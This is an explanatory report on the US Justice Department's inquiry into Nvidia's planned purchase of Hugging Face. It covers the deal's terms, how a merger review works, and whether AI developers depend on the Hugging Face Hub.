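# The US Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

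## Hugging Face, Nvidia and the terms of the deal

Hugging Face runs the main website on which AI developers share open models. Nvidia is the largest maker of the chips that train and run such models. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. On 28 October Reuters reported that the US Department of Justice was looking into the purchase. According to Stan (2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*), the department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. In early December the sale still needed regulators' approval.

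The two companies mostly sell different things, so the reason for concern is less obvious than if one chipmaker were buying another. Following a single model from those who train it to those who use it helps explain the concern.

### One model from upload to use

Take an invented case. A small laboratory trains a model that reads insurance claims in Portuguese. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and at the end the laboratory has those numbers in a set of files. If it keeps the files on its own servers and sells only access, as OpenAI does with its main ChatGPT models, the model is closed. If it publishes the files so that anyone may download and run the model, under the terms of a licence, it has released an open-weight model. ("Weights" is the everyday word for the parameters.)

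The laboratory now needs somewhere to put the files, such as a model hub, a site where developers publish, find and download models and datasets. Hugging Face's model hub is called the Hub. The laboratory opens a page there, uploads the files, states the licence and describes what the model can do. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, likens the site to GitHub, where programmers share source code.

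To run a model from its files, software has to rebuild the network and load the numbers into it. For many models, that software is Transformers, a free library that Hugging Face maintains. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, calling the library "the gatekeeper for model releases". He presumably meant that a model with a new design is much harder to use until Transformers supports it.

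An insurer in Lisbon finds the model, tests it against a few others and downloads it to read claims. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and for a sizable model it requires an accelerator, a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are accelerators, and so are AMD's GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). If the model has 8 billion parameters and each takes up two bytes, the parameters alone fill 16 gigabytes of the chip's memory. Few insurers keep their own accelerators. This one can rent them by the hour from a cloud company and install the model itself, or it can pay someone to host the model and answer its requests. Hugging Face sells such hosting and runs it on Nvidia GPUs, as Fortune (2026) noted in August.

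The laboratory gave the model away, and the Hub distributed it for free. The only payment comes at the last step, when the insurer rents computing power, and some of that money has in effect already gone to whichever chipmaker supplied the machines. Hartford complains that Hugging Face "never found a way for us to monetize our creations".

Users choose models on Hugging Face, and Nvidia earns its money when they run them. Competition lawyers would call this a vertical merger, meaning one between firms at different stages of supply, or firms whose products customers use together, rather than between direct competitors. Hajdari (2026), writing for Euronews, places Nvidia and Hugging Face "at opposite ends of the AI supply chain". That description is a little loose, because Nvidia also publishes its own models, and Fortune observed that the purchase would take it back into cloud computing, a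 business it had reportedly scaled back about a year before. The two companies may therefore overlap in renting out computing power, but this overlap looks small beside the vertical link. Unlike a merger of competitors, a vertical merger doesn't directly remove a choice for customers, so the concern is whether rivals can still get what they need on fair terms.

### What Hugging Face does and how it earns money

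Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, three French entrepreneurs living in New York, founded Hugging Face in 2016 and named it after an emoji. Delangue is its chief executive. In the blog post announcing the deal, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang (2026) says that more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators use the site to share more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. He adds that more than 200,000 companies use it to find, test, adapt and deploy AI.

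These figures are imprecise. Huang does not define "use", which could mean a single download or daily activity. Shortly before the announcement, SiliconANGLE still gave a figure of 13 million developers, perhaps from an older count. Forlini calls the 200,000 companies "enterprise clients", which suggests they are paying customers, but Huang wrote only that they use the platform.

The Hub's public side and the software libraries are free. They attract developers, some of whom pay Hugging Face for additional services. Deutscher identifies cloud services for AI development teams as the main source of revenue. One of these gives a company a private version of the Hub for its own models and data. Others host a company's models on managed machines, an option the Lisbon insurer might use. Hugging Face also sells accounts to individuals and gives developers access to many hosted models through one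 interface. SiliconANGLE compares the latter service with OpenRouter, a marketplace for more than 400 models. The company's sidelines include a robotic duck on rollerblades, launched in late August, which took more than $5 million in sales in five days.

All this brings in about $150 million a year, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. If all of it came from those 200,000 companies, they would be paying an average of $750 a year each. Some large customers surely pay far more, so most of the companies must pay little or nothing.

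Before it made its offer, Nvidia was already an investor in Hugging Face, a supplier to it and a heavy user of the Hub. In 2023 it joined a $235 million funding round, led by Salesforce Ventures, that valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm also invested in that round, so part of the purchase price will go to Nvidia's competitors, as Deutscher points out. Nvidia supplied the GPUs behind Hugging Face's paid hosting, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Buy Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion in Open-AI Push* (2026) mentions an arrangement that offers developers Nvidia computing through Hugging Face. Huang calls Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data on the Hub, with more than 500 models and more than 250 datasets.

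### Price and terms

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Nvidia set out the terms in an 8-K (accession number 0001045810-26-000078), the form on which companies listed in the United States report significant events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a summary of the filing on the index secwatch.observer, gives the terms as about $11.9 billion for Hugging Face's stockholders and up to $1 billion in equity to keep its employees. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* gives the same split. The secwatch.observer summary adds that the stockholders will get cash, but this is less reliable than the two sums because a language model wrote the summary.

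The sums add up to $12.9 billion, so the headline price of $12,930,300,000 includes the whole retention pool. Hugging Face's owners will receive closer to $11.9 billion, and Nvidia will spend less than the headline price if it does not grant all the equity in the pool.

Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approvals and customary closing conditions. According to secwatch.observer's summary, the filing also contains a commitment to keep the platform open and support other chipmakers' products, and a new warning to investors that governments could hurt the platform by restricting open-source models. The summary gives no termination fee and no date after which either side may walk away. In a long review, those terms would determine how long the companies must wait for a regulator's decision and how much Nvidia must pay if it abandons the deal.

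Dividing the price by the reported revenue gives the figure that most struck the press:

$12.93 billion ÷ $150 million ≈ 86

On the stockholders' $11.9 billion alone, the multiple is about 79. The revenue figure is less certain than the price. Stanciuc links the $150 million to a report by the news site TechCrunch and cites no statement by the company, which is privately held. The figure is also "annualised", meaning that revenue from a shorter period was scaled up to a year, which can mislead badly when sales are uneven. The same method applied to the duck's first five days would produce $365 million a year, more than double the reported revenue of the entire company. Still, the error would have to be enormous to change the general picture. The multiple on the full price would be about 65 with revenue of $200 million, and about 129 with $100 million.

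Such a price is hard to justify by growth alone. Delangue told reporters that he wants to reach 100 million AI builders within a few years. If he got there from 18 million and revenue rose in proportion, Hugging Face would take in about $830 million a year, and Nvidia would still have paid more than 15 times that. Buyers of young technology companies do sometimes pay for hopes on this scale. In August, the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion. But Deutscher thinks Hugging Face's paid products are probably not Nvidia's main reason for buying it, and others have proposed reasons that would not show up in Hugging Face's accounts. Forlini argues that Nvidia is looking to open-weight models for future chip sales because large customers such as Microsoft and Amazon are developing their own chips. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Deutscher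 that Nvidia would see which models and datasets are becoming popular before the wider market does. Fortune suggested that Hugging Face could use cloud capacity that Nvidia has guaranteed and that would otherwise sit idle. These are outsiders' inferences, and a price of 86 times annual revenue is consistent with all of them, but also with Nvidia simply having paid too much.

Stanciuc calls the Hugging Face deal by far Nvidia's largest acquisition, ahead of its $6.9 billion deal for Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2019. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision*, ranks it second if a $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq is counted.

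### How the deal came about

Huang wrote that Delangue approached him about a sale, and "came to me as he considered the next chapter" of Hugging Face. Delangue's remarks to reporters on 3 September are consistent with this account but do not directly confirm it. He said that Hugging Face had always had plenty of offers and had turned them down, but that "this summer the planets aligned" and its leaders became convinced that Nvidia would be the right home.

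That was a reversal if an earlier report is correct. According to Forlini, the Financial Times reported that in 2025 Hugging Face refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation. The stake of roughly 7% would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, and the founders wanted to keep the platform independent. Delangue did not confirm the offer and said that reporting on the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality". Deutscher mentions reports that Salesforce tried to buy the company in 2026, before Nvidia did.

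Who approached whom matters only slightly to the competition case. If Delangue did approach Huang, it is harder to argue that Nvidia set out to capture a neutral platform, but Nvidia could still do the same things with the platform once it owned it.

Negotiations began only a few weeks before the announcement, according to CNBC, which Deutscher cites. Business Insider broke the news of takeover interest between 22 and 24 August; Fortune and Deutscher give slightly different dates. On 26 August The Information (2026) reported an agreement at $12.9 billion, citing one person with knowledge of it. Nvidia confirmed the deal on 3 September, and Delangue told CNBC that Hugging Face would stay a neutral platform inside Nvidia, according to Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. The Justice Department's questions were reported eight weeks later.

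On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect, and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would serve as interim chief executive. On 23 November the company announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang in all three posts, also with immediate effect.

Other sources give different dates. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises made about the deal, cites another 8-K showing that the board accepted the resignation on 11 November, a day before the press release. That date is compatible with Nvidia's announcement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) dates the return to 1 December, which is incompatible with the announcement because the reinstatement took effect on 23 November.

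The episode mattered to Hugging Face because Huang had personally argued for open models. He had co-written an open letter supporting them that summer, and the assurances about the platform's future went out under his name. On 13 November, Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty over Nvidia's strategy and reported that Delangue had reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI. On 4 December, with Huang back in charge, EconoTimes reported Delangue as saying that the leadership changes had not derailed the plan and that the companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027. The article neither quotes him directly nor mentions where he spoke, and it gets the date of Huang's return wrong, so it is weak evidence of his exact position. The timetable does match the one Nvidia filed in September, which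 runs to 30 June 2027.

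## What the Justice Department has asked and how a merger review works

On 28 October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Justice Department officials were asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Their questions included whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" by owning the site, and whether it could use Hugging Face against its rivals. Stan attributes the quoted phrase to Reuters, so it may come from an official, one of the two sources or the reporter. The phrase describes a concern, not a legal charge.

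EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) says officials also asked how the deal might affect Hugging Face's own competitors. They asked more generally about Nvidia's investments, acquisitions and sales practices, and whether it had pressured customers. A Chinese account of the same Reuters report, 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, describes three other deals that officials have examined. Nvidia bought Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. It also licensed technology and hired engineers from Groq.

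Those wider questions come from an investigation of Nvidia's conduct that began under President Biden, and journalists disagree about how the Hugging Face questions relate to it. Stan describes them as running alongside the older investigation, while *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, treats them as part of it. The difference matters because a merger and a company's past conduct fall under different legal tests.

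According to EconoTimes, CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but did not report the specific questions, which leaves Reuters as the only source for them. CNBC apparently relied on a single person, who could be one of the two Reuters spoke to. AiSeek's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026), a machine-written summary of CNBC's article, adds that the department was gathering information from Nvidia itself. That would be unsurprising, but a machine summary is poor evidence for it, and 鲍 mentions only questions to various parties.

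Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters, and Hugging Face did not respond. One report on the inquiry also cites Nvidia's assurance that the platform will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, but Nvidia gave that assurance in September, not in response to the inquiry.

The department's spokesperson declined to discuss a pending matter but added that the department "will continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence". (The White House uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI.) 鲍 gives a fuller version of the sentence, which refers to the department under President Trump and ends with the benefit to the American people. This could be a hint that the department will go easy on an American AI company, or a claim that policing competition helps AI advance. It mentions neither Nvidia nor the deal, so it deserves little weight either way. 鲍 saw no sign that Trump was directly involved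 in the investigation of Nvidia, but noted that Trump has held Nvidia shares and gave Huang a national science medal.

### The stages of a merger review

In a merger review, an authority examines whether a planned acquisition may harm competition. In the United States, the Justice Department shares this work with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the two agree which of them will review each deal. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify both before completing a large acquisition. The threshold in 2026 is a little over $130 million, and Nvidia is paying nearly a hundred times that.

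Notification starts a 30-day waiting period, during which the buyer may not take control. Officials read the companies' own documents about the deal and call customers and competitors. In this case they might ask AMD how it gets new models running on its chips, or a cloud company what it would do if the Hub became slower or more expensive. Usually they find nothing that worries them, the period runs out, and the companies may close the deal.

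If officials are nearly satisfied but want a few more weeks, the buyer can withdraw its notification and resubmit it within two business days, which starts another 30-day waiting period. If officials have serious doubts, they issue a second request, a formal demand for documents and data. The companies then may not close the deal until both have substantially complied and a further 30 days have passed.

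How long this takes depends largely on the companies, which commonly need several months to collect years of emails, contracts and sales records. They often also sign a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal for perhaps 60 or 90 days after complying, so that officials have time to read the records.

The department can then drop the matter, settle, or sue. A settlement usually requires the companies to promise certain conduct or sell a business. The department cannot block a merger itself, so if it sues, it must ask a federal judge for an injunction. Many companies abandon the merger once the department sues, because a trial would outlast their financing or their patience, and in those cases no judge rules on the merits.

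A merger gets "clearance" when the department lets the waiting period end. The term is slightly misleading, because the department does not certify that the merger is harmless and can still sue later, even after the companies have combined.

In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer form for the first notification, which required companies to describe their supply relationships with each other and with each other's competitors. A federal judge in Texas struck it down a year later. If the older, shorter form applied when Nvidia and Hugging Face filed, officials would have learned less from the filing about these supply relationships, which are what matter in this deal, and would have had more reason to ask outsiders about them.

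For their analysis officials have the Merger Guidelines that the two authorities published in December 2023. The Trump administration's appointees kept them in force in February 2025. Three of the eleven guidelines resemble the reported questions:

- One covers mergers that let a company limit its rivals' access to something they need in order to compete. The question about hurting rivals fits here.
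- Another covers mergers that entrench or extend a dominant position, and "capturing" a distribution point would be a way of doing so.
- A third deals with companies that make a series of acquisitions. Officials have reportedly asked about several of Nvidia's.

The department has not cited any guideline, so the resemblance is inferred from press reports. The guidelines do not bind judges, and the authorities can replace them.

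### What a question, a demand and a complaint imply

News reports use "probe", "inquiry" and "investigation" for almost anything a competition authority does. These words can refer to at least four steps, which differ greatly in legal force.

An informal question comes by telephone, letter or questionnaire, and the recipient does not have to answer. It implies little more than that an official wanted the answer. New Straits Times' *nvidia did not receive us justice dept subpoena* (2024) mentions that officials were then examining whether Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, for a reported $700 million, would tighten its hold on AI computing. Nvidia completed the purchase at the end of that year.

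A civil investigative demand is compulsory. The department can use one in a merger review or a conduct investigation, and can send it to any company or person likely to hold relevant documents or information, including competitors and customers not suspected of wrongdoing. The department doesn't need a judge's approval to issue a demand, but the recipient can challenge it in court. A demand implies that the department has opened a formal civil investigation and wants evidence it can rely on, not that the recipient broke the law.

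Journalists often call such a demand a subpoena, which caused some confusion in 2024. Reuters' *Nvidia gets subpoena from US DoJ, Bloomberg News reports* (2024) relayed Bloomberg's report that the department had moved from questionnaires to legally binding requests in its investigation of Nvidia. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena, but both statements could be accurate if Bloomberg was using the word loosely.

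In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a more recent example, an investigation of whether Nvidia chose a licence and hired Groq's founder to avoid a merger review. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported in September that the department had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information about that deal. No comparable report exists for Hugging Face. This may be because the two matters are at different stages, or only because of what sources chose to tell reporters, since people also use "asking" for compulsory demands.

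A second request is used only in merger review and goes to the merging companies. Unlike a civil investigative demand, it stops them from closing the deal. It implies that officials could not rule out a problem in the first waiting period. In recent years the authorities have issued second requests in roughly 2% of notified deals, so receiving one is a bad sign. Many of those deals still go through, with or without a settlement.

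A complaint is the public document that opens a lawsuit. It commits the department to a specific account of which market would suffer and how, but the department must still prove its allegations. The reported questions about Hugging Face are far short of a complaint. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and need not lead to a lawsuit.

### A forecast about a deal and a finding about conduct

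Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In 1962 the Supreme Court read "may be" as a concern with probabilities, not certainties, so a court has to predict the merger's effect. The department does not have to show that Nvidia has done anything wrong, or even has a monopoly, although a strong market position makes harm easier to predict. But a bare possibility of harm is not enough, and judges have differed over how firm the prediction must be when the merging companies do not compete directly.

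Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by exclusionary conduct. To win, the department must prove that the company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting rivals out, not simply by making a better product or being lucky. Such cases are slow. The department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge did not find Google liable until August 2024.

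Suppose a popular new model works on Nvidia's chips from the first day, but AMD's engineers wait three months for a fix to Transformers, the library Hugging Face maintains. In 2026 the delay would not be a Section 2 offence by Nvidia, because Nvidia does not control the library. In a Section 7 case, the department could argue that the purchase would make such delays more likely. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face in 2029 and deliberately caused the delays, the department could use them as evidence under Section 2, but it would also have to prove a monopoly and harm to competition.

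The reported questions involve both laws. Section 7 fits the question of whether Nvidia would capture a distribution point, which is about the future, and Section 2 fits the question of whether it has pressured customers. Evidence of past pressure could also matter to the merger review. If officials found that Nvidia had used scarce chips to punish customers who bought elsewhere, they would have a reason to expect similar behaviour with the Hub. Finding no such conduct would help Nvidia less than finding it would hurt, because a company that buys a new business can also gain a new way to exclude rivals.

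### Where the review stood in early December

By early December 2026 neither the companies nor the department had disclosed the date of the Hart-Scott-Rodino notification, and no second request, settlement or complaint was public. On 29 October 方 reported that there had been no second request or formal challenge, and concluded that officials were still only asking questions. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the law keeps notifications confidential and the authorities do not normally announce second requests. The public learns of one only if a company discloses it or somebody leaks it. A complaint would be public, so the absence of one indicates that the department had not sued.

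Nvidia's report for the quarter that ended on 25 October, due on 4 December, could have included news of the review. On the due date, Nvidia instead filed a notice that the report would be late because of material weaknesses in its internal controls, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). It had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), and it promised to file within the five-day extension for quarterly reports. The report might still not mention the review, because Nvidia is so large that it could judge a second request on a $12.93 billion purchase too minor to disclose.

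The delay comes from a separate matter, the Nvidia board's investigation of Huang and a former executive. The company's notice said that senior management had not reported relationships as its policy requires. The Justice Department is also investigating how servers with Nvidia's chips reached China despite US export controls. *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying on 6 December that the department had investigations "going into" Nvidia "because of who they are and other companies that they deal with". He was talking about exports, not market power. *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the investigations concern "the servers that end up in China". He said the department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang. None of these investigations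 bears on whether the Hugging Face deal would harm competition, although they could distract the people who have to answer a second request.

No authority outside the United States had publicly confirmed a review of the purchase either. Stan mentions France's antitrust investigation of Nvidia, but that began before the deal and concerns the company's conduct.

The deal's price does not by itself trigger a European Union review, because the EU's main tests are based on revenue. The first test requires at least two of the companies to each have more than €250 million in EU sales, but Hugging Face reportedly takes in about $150 million a year worldwide. A second test requires €100 million each in the EU, among other conditions, and Hugging Face could pass it only if most of its revenue came from Europe. A member state with the power to examine the deal could still refer it to the European Commission,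 as Italy did with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in 2024. The Commission approved that purchase without conditions. Germany also has a test based on a deal's price, and Britain has one that can cover a purchase by a company with a large market share even when the target is small. Nobody has announced a review in any of these places.

### An illustrative calendar

According to EconoTimes, Nvidia signed the agreement on 2 September. That left the companies 301 days until 30 June 2027, the end of the period in which they expect to close. Nobody has published the dates that determine whether that is enough time, so the calendar below uses invented ones. It assumes that both companies notified the government on 2 October, that they took just under four months to comply with a second request, and that they had promised to wait 90 more days before closing. The last column also assumes that the judge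 takes five months to rule.

| Step | No second request | Second request, no lawsuit | Second request and lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies notify | 2 October 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
| First waiting period ends | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Both companies comply | – | 26 February 2027 | 26 February 2027 |
| Promised wait ends | – | 27 May 2027 | 27 May 2027, when the department sues |
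| Judge rules | – | – | 27 October 2027 |
| Earliest closing under US law | 3 November 2026 | 28 May 2027 | Late October 2027, if the companies win |

(The thirtieth day after 2 October is a Sunday, so the first period runs to the Monday.)

In the middle column, the companies meet Nvidia's forecast with about five weeks to spare. If complying with the second request took six months instead of four, they would miss it. A lawsuit would delay the closing well beyond June unless the department sued much earlier than the table assumes.

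The forecast also suggests that Nvidia left time for delays when it signed. The earliest closing date in the forecast, 1 January 2027, was about four months after signing, whereas a company that expected no trouble could have hoped to close in the autumn. Nvidia may have been allowing for a second request or reviews abroad, or it may simply have been cautious after its experience with earlier deals.

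If the companies filed notice of the deal before 28 September, their first waiting period had ended by the time the Reuters article appeared. Questions at that point would suggest that the companies had withdrawn and refiled their notice, or that the department had issued a second request, though officials may also keep asking questions after a waiting period ends. If the companies filed later, the questions could be part of the ordinary telephone calls of the first 30 days. Without the filing date, we can't tell which explanation is right.

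### The argument behind the questions

The department has not published a theory of how the purchase would harm competition. What follows is a reconstruction from the reported questions and from the usual reasoning about vertical mergers. It has four premises:

1. Developers and rivals depend on Hugging Face.
2. Nvidia is dominant in accelerators.
3. Nvidia could use the Hub against rivals, and it would do so.
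4. Nothing offsets or prevents the harm.

If all four hold, the purchase may substantially lessen competition, which is what Section 7 forbids.

The first premise is that rivals depend on Hugging Face as a distribution point. Owning even the most popular hub would give Nvidia little power over anyone if developers could move their models to another site in an afternoon and users would follow. "Rivals" here includes AMD and Google, whose accelerators are useful only if models run on them, the other model hubs covered by EconoTimes' list of questions, and laboratories whose open-weight models compete with Nvidia's own. Each of them might depend on Hugging Face for something different, or not at all.

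Hugging Face's reported revenue is tiny compared with what accelerators earn, so a small shift of accelerator sales towards Nvidia could make up for a large loss at Hugging Face. But Nvidia already dominates that market and has fewer sales left to win, so its motive may be to keep customers from leaving.

Competition lawyers call the third premise foreclosure, which means cutting off or worsening rivals' access to something they need to compete. They examine whether a company would have the ability and the incentive to do this. Ability depends on technology and contracts, such as whether the Hub's owner can delay support for a competitor's chip without developers working around the delay. To judge incentive, they compare the profit from the chip sales Nvidia would gain with the loss of developers, customers and goodwill at Hugging Face. Nvidia could easily delete AMD's pages from the Hub,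 but it would probably lose more than it gained. Slightly worse support for AMD's chips would be harder to notice, so it might drive away fewer developers and customers, but it might also win Nvidia fewer chip sales.

The companies' reply concerns the fourth premise. Nvidia's money might improve the Hub for everyone, including rivals. Nvidia might honor its promises to keep the platform open, or a court might enforce them. Developers might leave quickly enough to make any abuse unprofitable, although that could equally count against the third premise.

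Because the argument needs all four premises, somebody could find each one fairly convincing and still doubt the conclusion. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all four would hold about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The chances are surely not independent. For instance, the more developers depend on the Hub, the fewer would leave if Nvidia misused it, which makes the third premise more likely too. A judge would weigh evidence rather than multiply percentages. The department would first have to present evidence that the deal was likely to harm competition, which covers roughly the first three premises. The companies would then have to produce evidence that the harm was unlikely or that benefits would outweigh it. The department would still have the final burden of persuading the judge.

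## Whether AI developers depend on Hugging Face

A distribution point is a place that goods pass through on their way to users, such as a port or an app store. The Hub is certainly one for open-weight models, but the important issue is how much power comes with owning it, which the word "fundamental" in the reported question does not specify.

A platform has market power, rather than just popularity, if it can get worse or charge more and still keep enough users to profit from the change. An essential facility meets a stricter test, because rivals cannot do without it and cannot reasonably build their own. In 1912 the Supreme Court made the owners of the railway bridges into St Louis share them with competing railways. American courts rarely go that far today, and in 2004 the Supreme Court wrote that it had never recognised an essential-facilities doctrine.

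In a Section 7 case, the department would only have to show that rivals use the Hub to compete and that worse access would probably weaken them, not that the Hub is essential. Under the 2023 guidelines, officials generally infer that a company has or is close to having monopoly power over such a product if its market share is above 50%. To calculate that share, they first have to define the market.

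### Testing a market where most users pay nothing

Competition authorities usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They take a group of similar products and ask whether a single company that owned them all would profit from raising the price slightly, often by 5%, and keeping it there. If too many customers would switch to something outside the group, the group is too narrow, so officials add the closest substitute and repeat the test.

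Most of the Hub is free, so raising its price by 5 per cent would leave it at zero. Even a one-dollar charge would be a large change, because many people abandon a free service when they have to enter a card number. A price test could work for the paid plans, which include a set allowance of download bandwidth according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, but it would not cover people who use the Hub for free.

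The guidelines therefore also allow a test based on worse terms, such as a small but lasting fall in quality. Downloads might become slower, or Hugging Face might tighten its limits on how fast users can request files. It already varies those limits between users. In August 2026 Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit laboratory that publishes open models, announced that its Hub traffic was now exempt from the standard limits.

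Here is how a quality test might run, with invented numbers. One company owns every hub for open-weight models. Ten million people use them, and paid services earn the company $200 million a year after the cost of providing them, or $20 per user. By letting all downloads become 10% slower, it saves $12 million a year. It breaks even if this many users leave:

$12 million ÷ $20 = 600,000 users, or 6%

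If 3% leave, the company loses $6 million in earnings but still makes $6 million more overall, so hosting open-weight models is a separate market. If 10% leave, perhaps for the big cloud companies' catalogues, it loses $20 million in earnings and is $8 million worse off overall. Officials would then add those catalogues to the market and repeat the test.

The $20 average could come from 200,000 users paying $1,000 each and the rest paying nothing. In that case, the company could lose millions of non-paying users without losing revenue at first, although a hub with fewer people and models would eventually be worth less to those who pay. If only paying users left, 12,000 departures would cancel the saving. Officials would therefore need to know which users would leave as well as how many, and nobody has published such figures for the Hub. They would also have to choose which decline in quality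 to consider, because a month's delay in supporting new models could bother far more people than slightly slower downloads. Because of these problems, courts also rely on internal documents and on how customers and companies in the industry describe their alternatives.

### Three candidate markets

Hugging Face looks strongest in hosting open-weight models, which is the narrowest plausible market. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) calls the Hub "the primary destination for open models". Its share is probably well above 50%, but there seems to be no published comparison of its downloads with those of other hubs.

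Nvidia would presumably prefer a market definition that includes closed models sold through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that closed models have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. On that estimate, the Hub's share of usage could be at most 20%, even if every open model reached its users through it.

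Whether closed models belong in the market depends on the customer. The Lisbon insurer needs a model to read its claims and might accept a closed one at the right price. A hospital that has to keep its records on its own machines could not use a closed model, nor could a developer who wants to alter a model's parameters. For AMD, a closed model is not a substitute, because the model's owner has already chosen the chips.

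A third possibility is paid inference, where Hugging Face competes with the cloud companies and OpenRouter. Its share is probably modest, since its reported revenue from all its services is $150 million a year. Customers in this market may never visit the Hub. Xiaomi released a large open model, MiMo-V2-Flash, in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2% of the text processed by OpenRouter's leading open models. Lambert and Brand found no comparable rise in its Hub downloads. The companies that ran the model needed its files, but each had to download them only once.

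A court could accept more than one of these markets. For people who want the files themselves, the narrow one seems the most realistic.

### What ties developers to the Hub

Laboratories publish on the Hub because users look for models there, and the models they publish attract more users. Economists call this a network effect, in which a service becomes more useful to each person as others join. A new hub would start with few models and therefore attract few users, even if its software were better. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the average period of engagement with a new model at about six weeks, so a laboratory that launched a model on a hub with few users would find it hard to make up for the lost attention later.

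Software also ties developers to Hugging Face. A programmer who uses its Transformers library normally types the name of a model, and the library downloads the files from the Hub unless the programmer specifies another source. Many scripts and tutorials contain these names, which work as addresses on Hugging Face's servers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped about two million models on the Hub and found that Transformers was the most common Hugging Face library.

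Copying a model's weights to another site leaves behind the discussions on its page and the links to adapted versions. By Hugging Face's count, developers have made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Someone looking for one that handles medical Portuguese can follow the links from Qwen's pages. Good pages may also help a model spread. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on the Hub and found that documentation and platform features helped distinguish the two groups, though popular models may attract people who write better pages.

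Companies also keep unpublished models in private repositories on Hugging Face. More than 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts, but this is weak evidence of dependence because an account could be one engineer's experiment. A company that has connected private repositories to its production systems, with permissions for each employee, would have to plan a substantial migration to leave.

### What loosens the ties

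Open weights are easier to move than most things hosted on a platform, because a copy works exactly as well as the original. But if a model has no licence, only its maker clearly has the right to publish copies elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues recorded the licences of 2,875 heavily downloaded models and found that in 2025, those with open-use licences accounted for 55% of downloads and those with no documented licence for 31%.

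Serving downloads also costs money. One million downloads of the 16-gigabyte model from the earlier example come to 16 million gigabytes. At an assumed five cents a gigabyte, the bandwidth would cost $800,000. Ai2 now has nearly two million gigabytes of storage on the Hub, and a small laboratory would struggle to find that much free storage and bandwidth elsewhere.

Larger organisations can run a mirror, a copy of a site's files on other servers, and a programmer can point Transformers to it by changing one setting. China is the closest thing to a test of how well this works. People in mainland China have been unable to reach Hugging Face normally since 2023. They use mirrors and ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba. In that time Chinese laboratories have become the leading makers of open models, so a national industry can evidently manage without ordinary access to the Hub. But the mirrors take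 their files from the Hub, and Chinese laboratories still upload to it, presumably to reach users abroad. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models there too, although it owns a competing hub.

Alibaba's practice is an example of multi-homing, or using several competing platforms at once. Multi-homing weakens the network effect because a new hub can attract laboratories without persuading them to leave the old one. A laboratory can upload the same files to the Hub, ModelScope and Kaggle in an afternoon. But this helps the Hub's rivals only if users also visit them, and users have little reason to while the Hub is free and has nearly everything.

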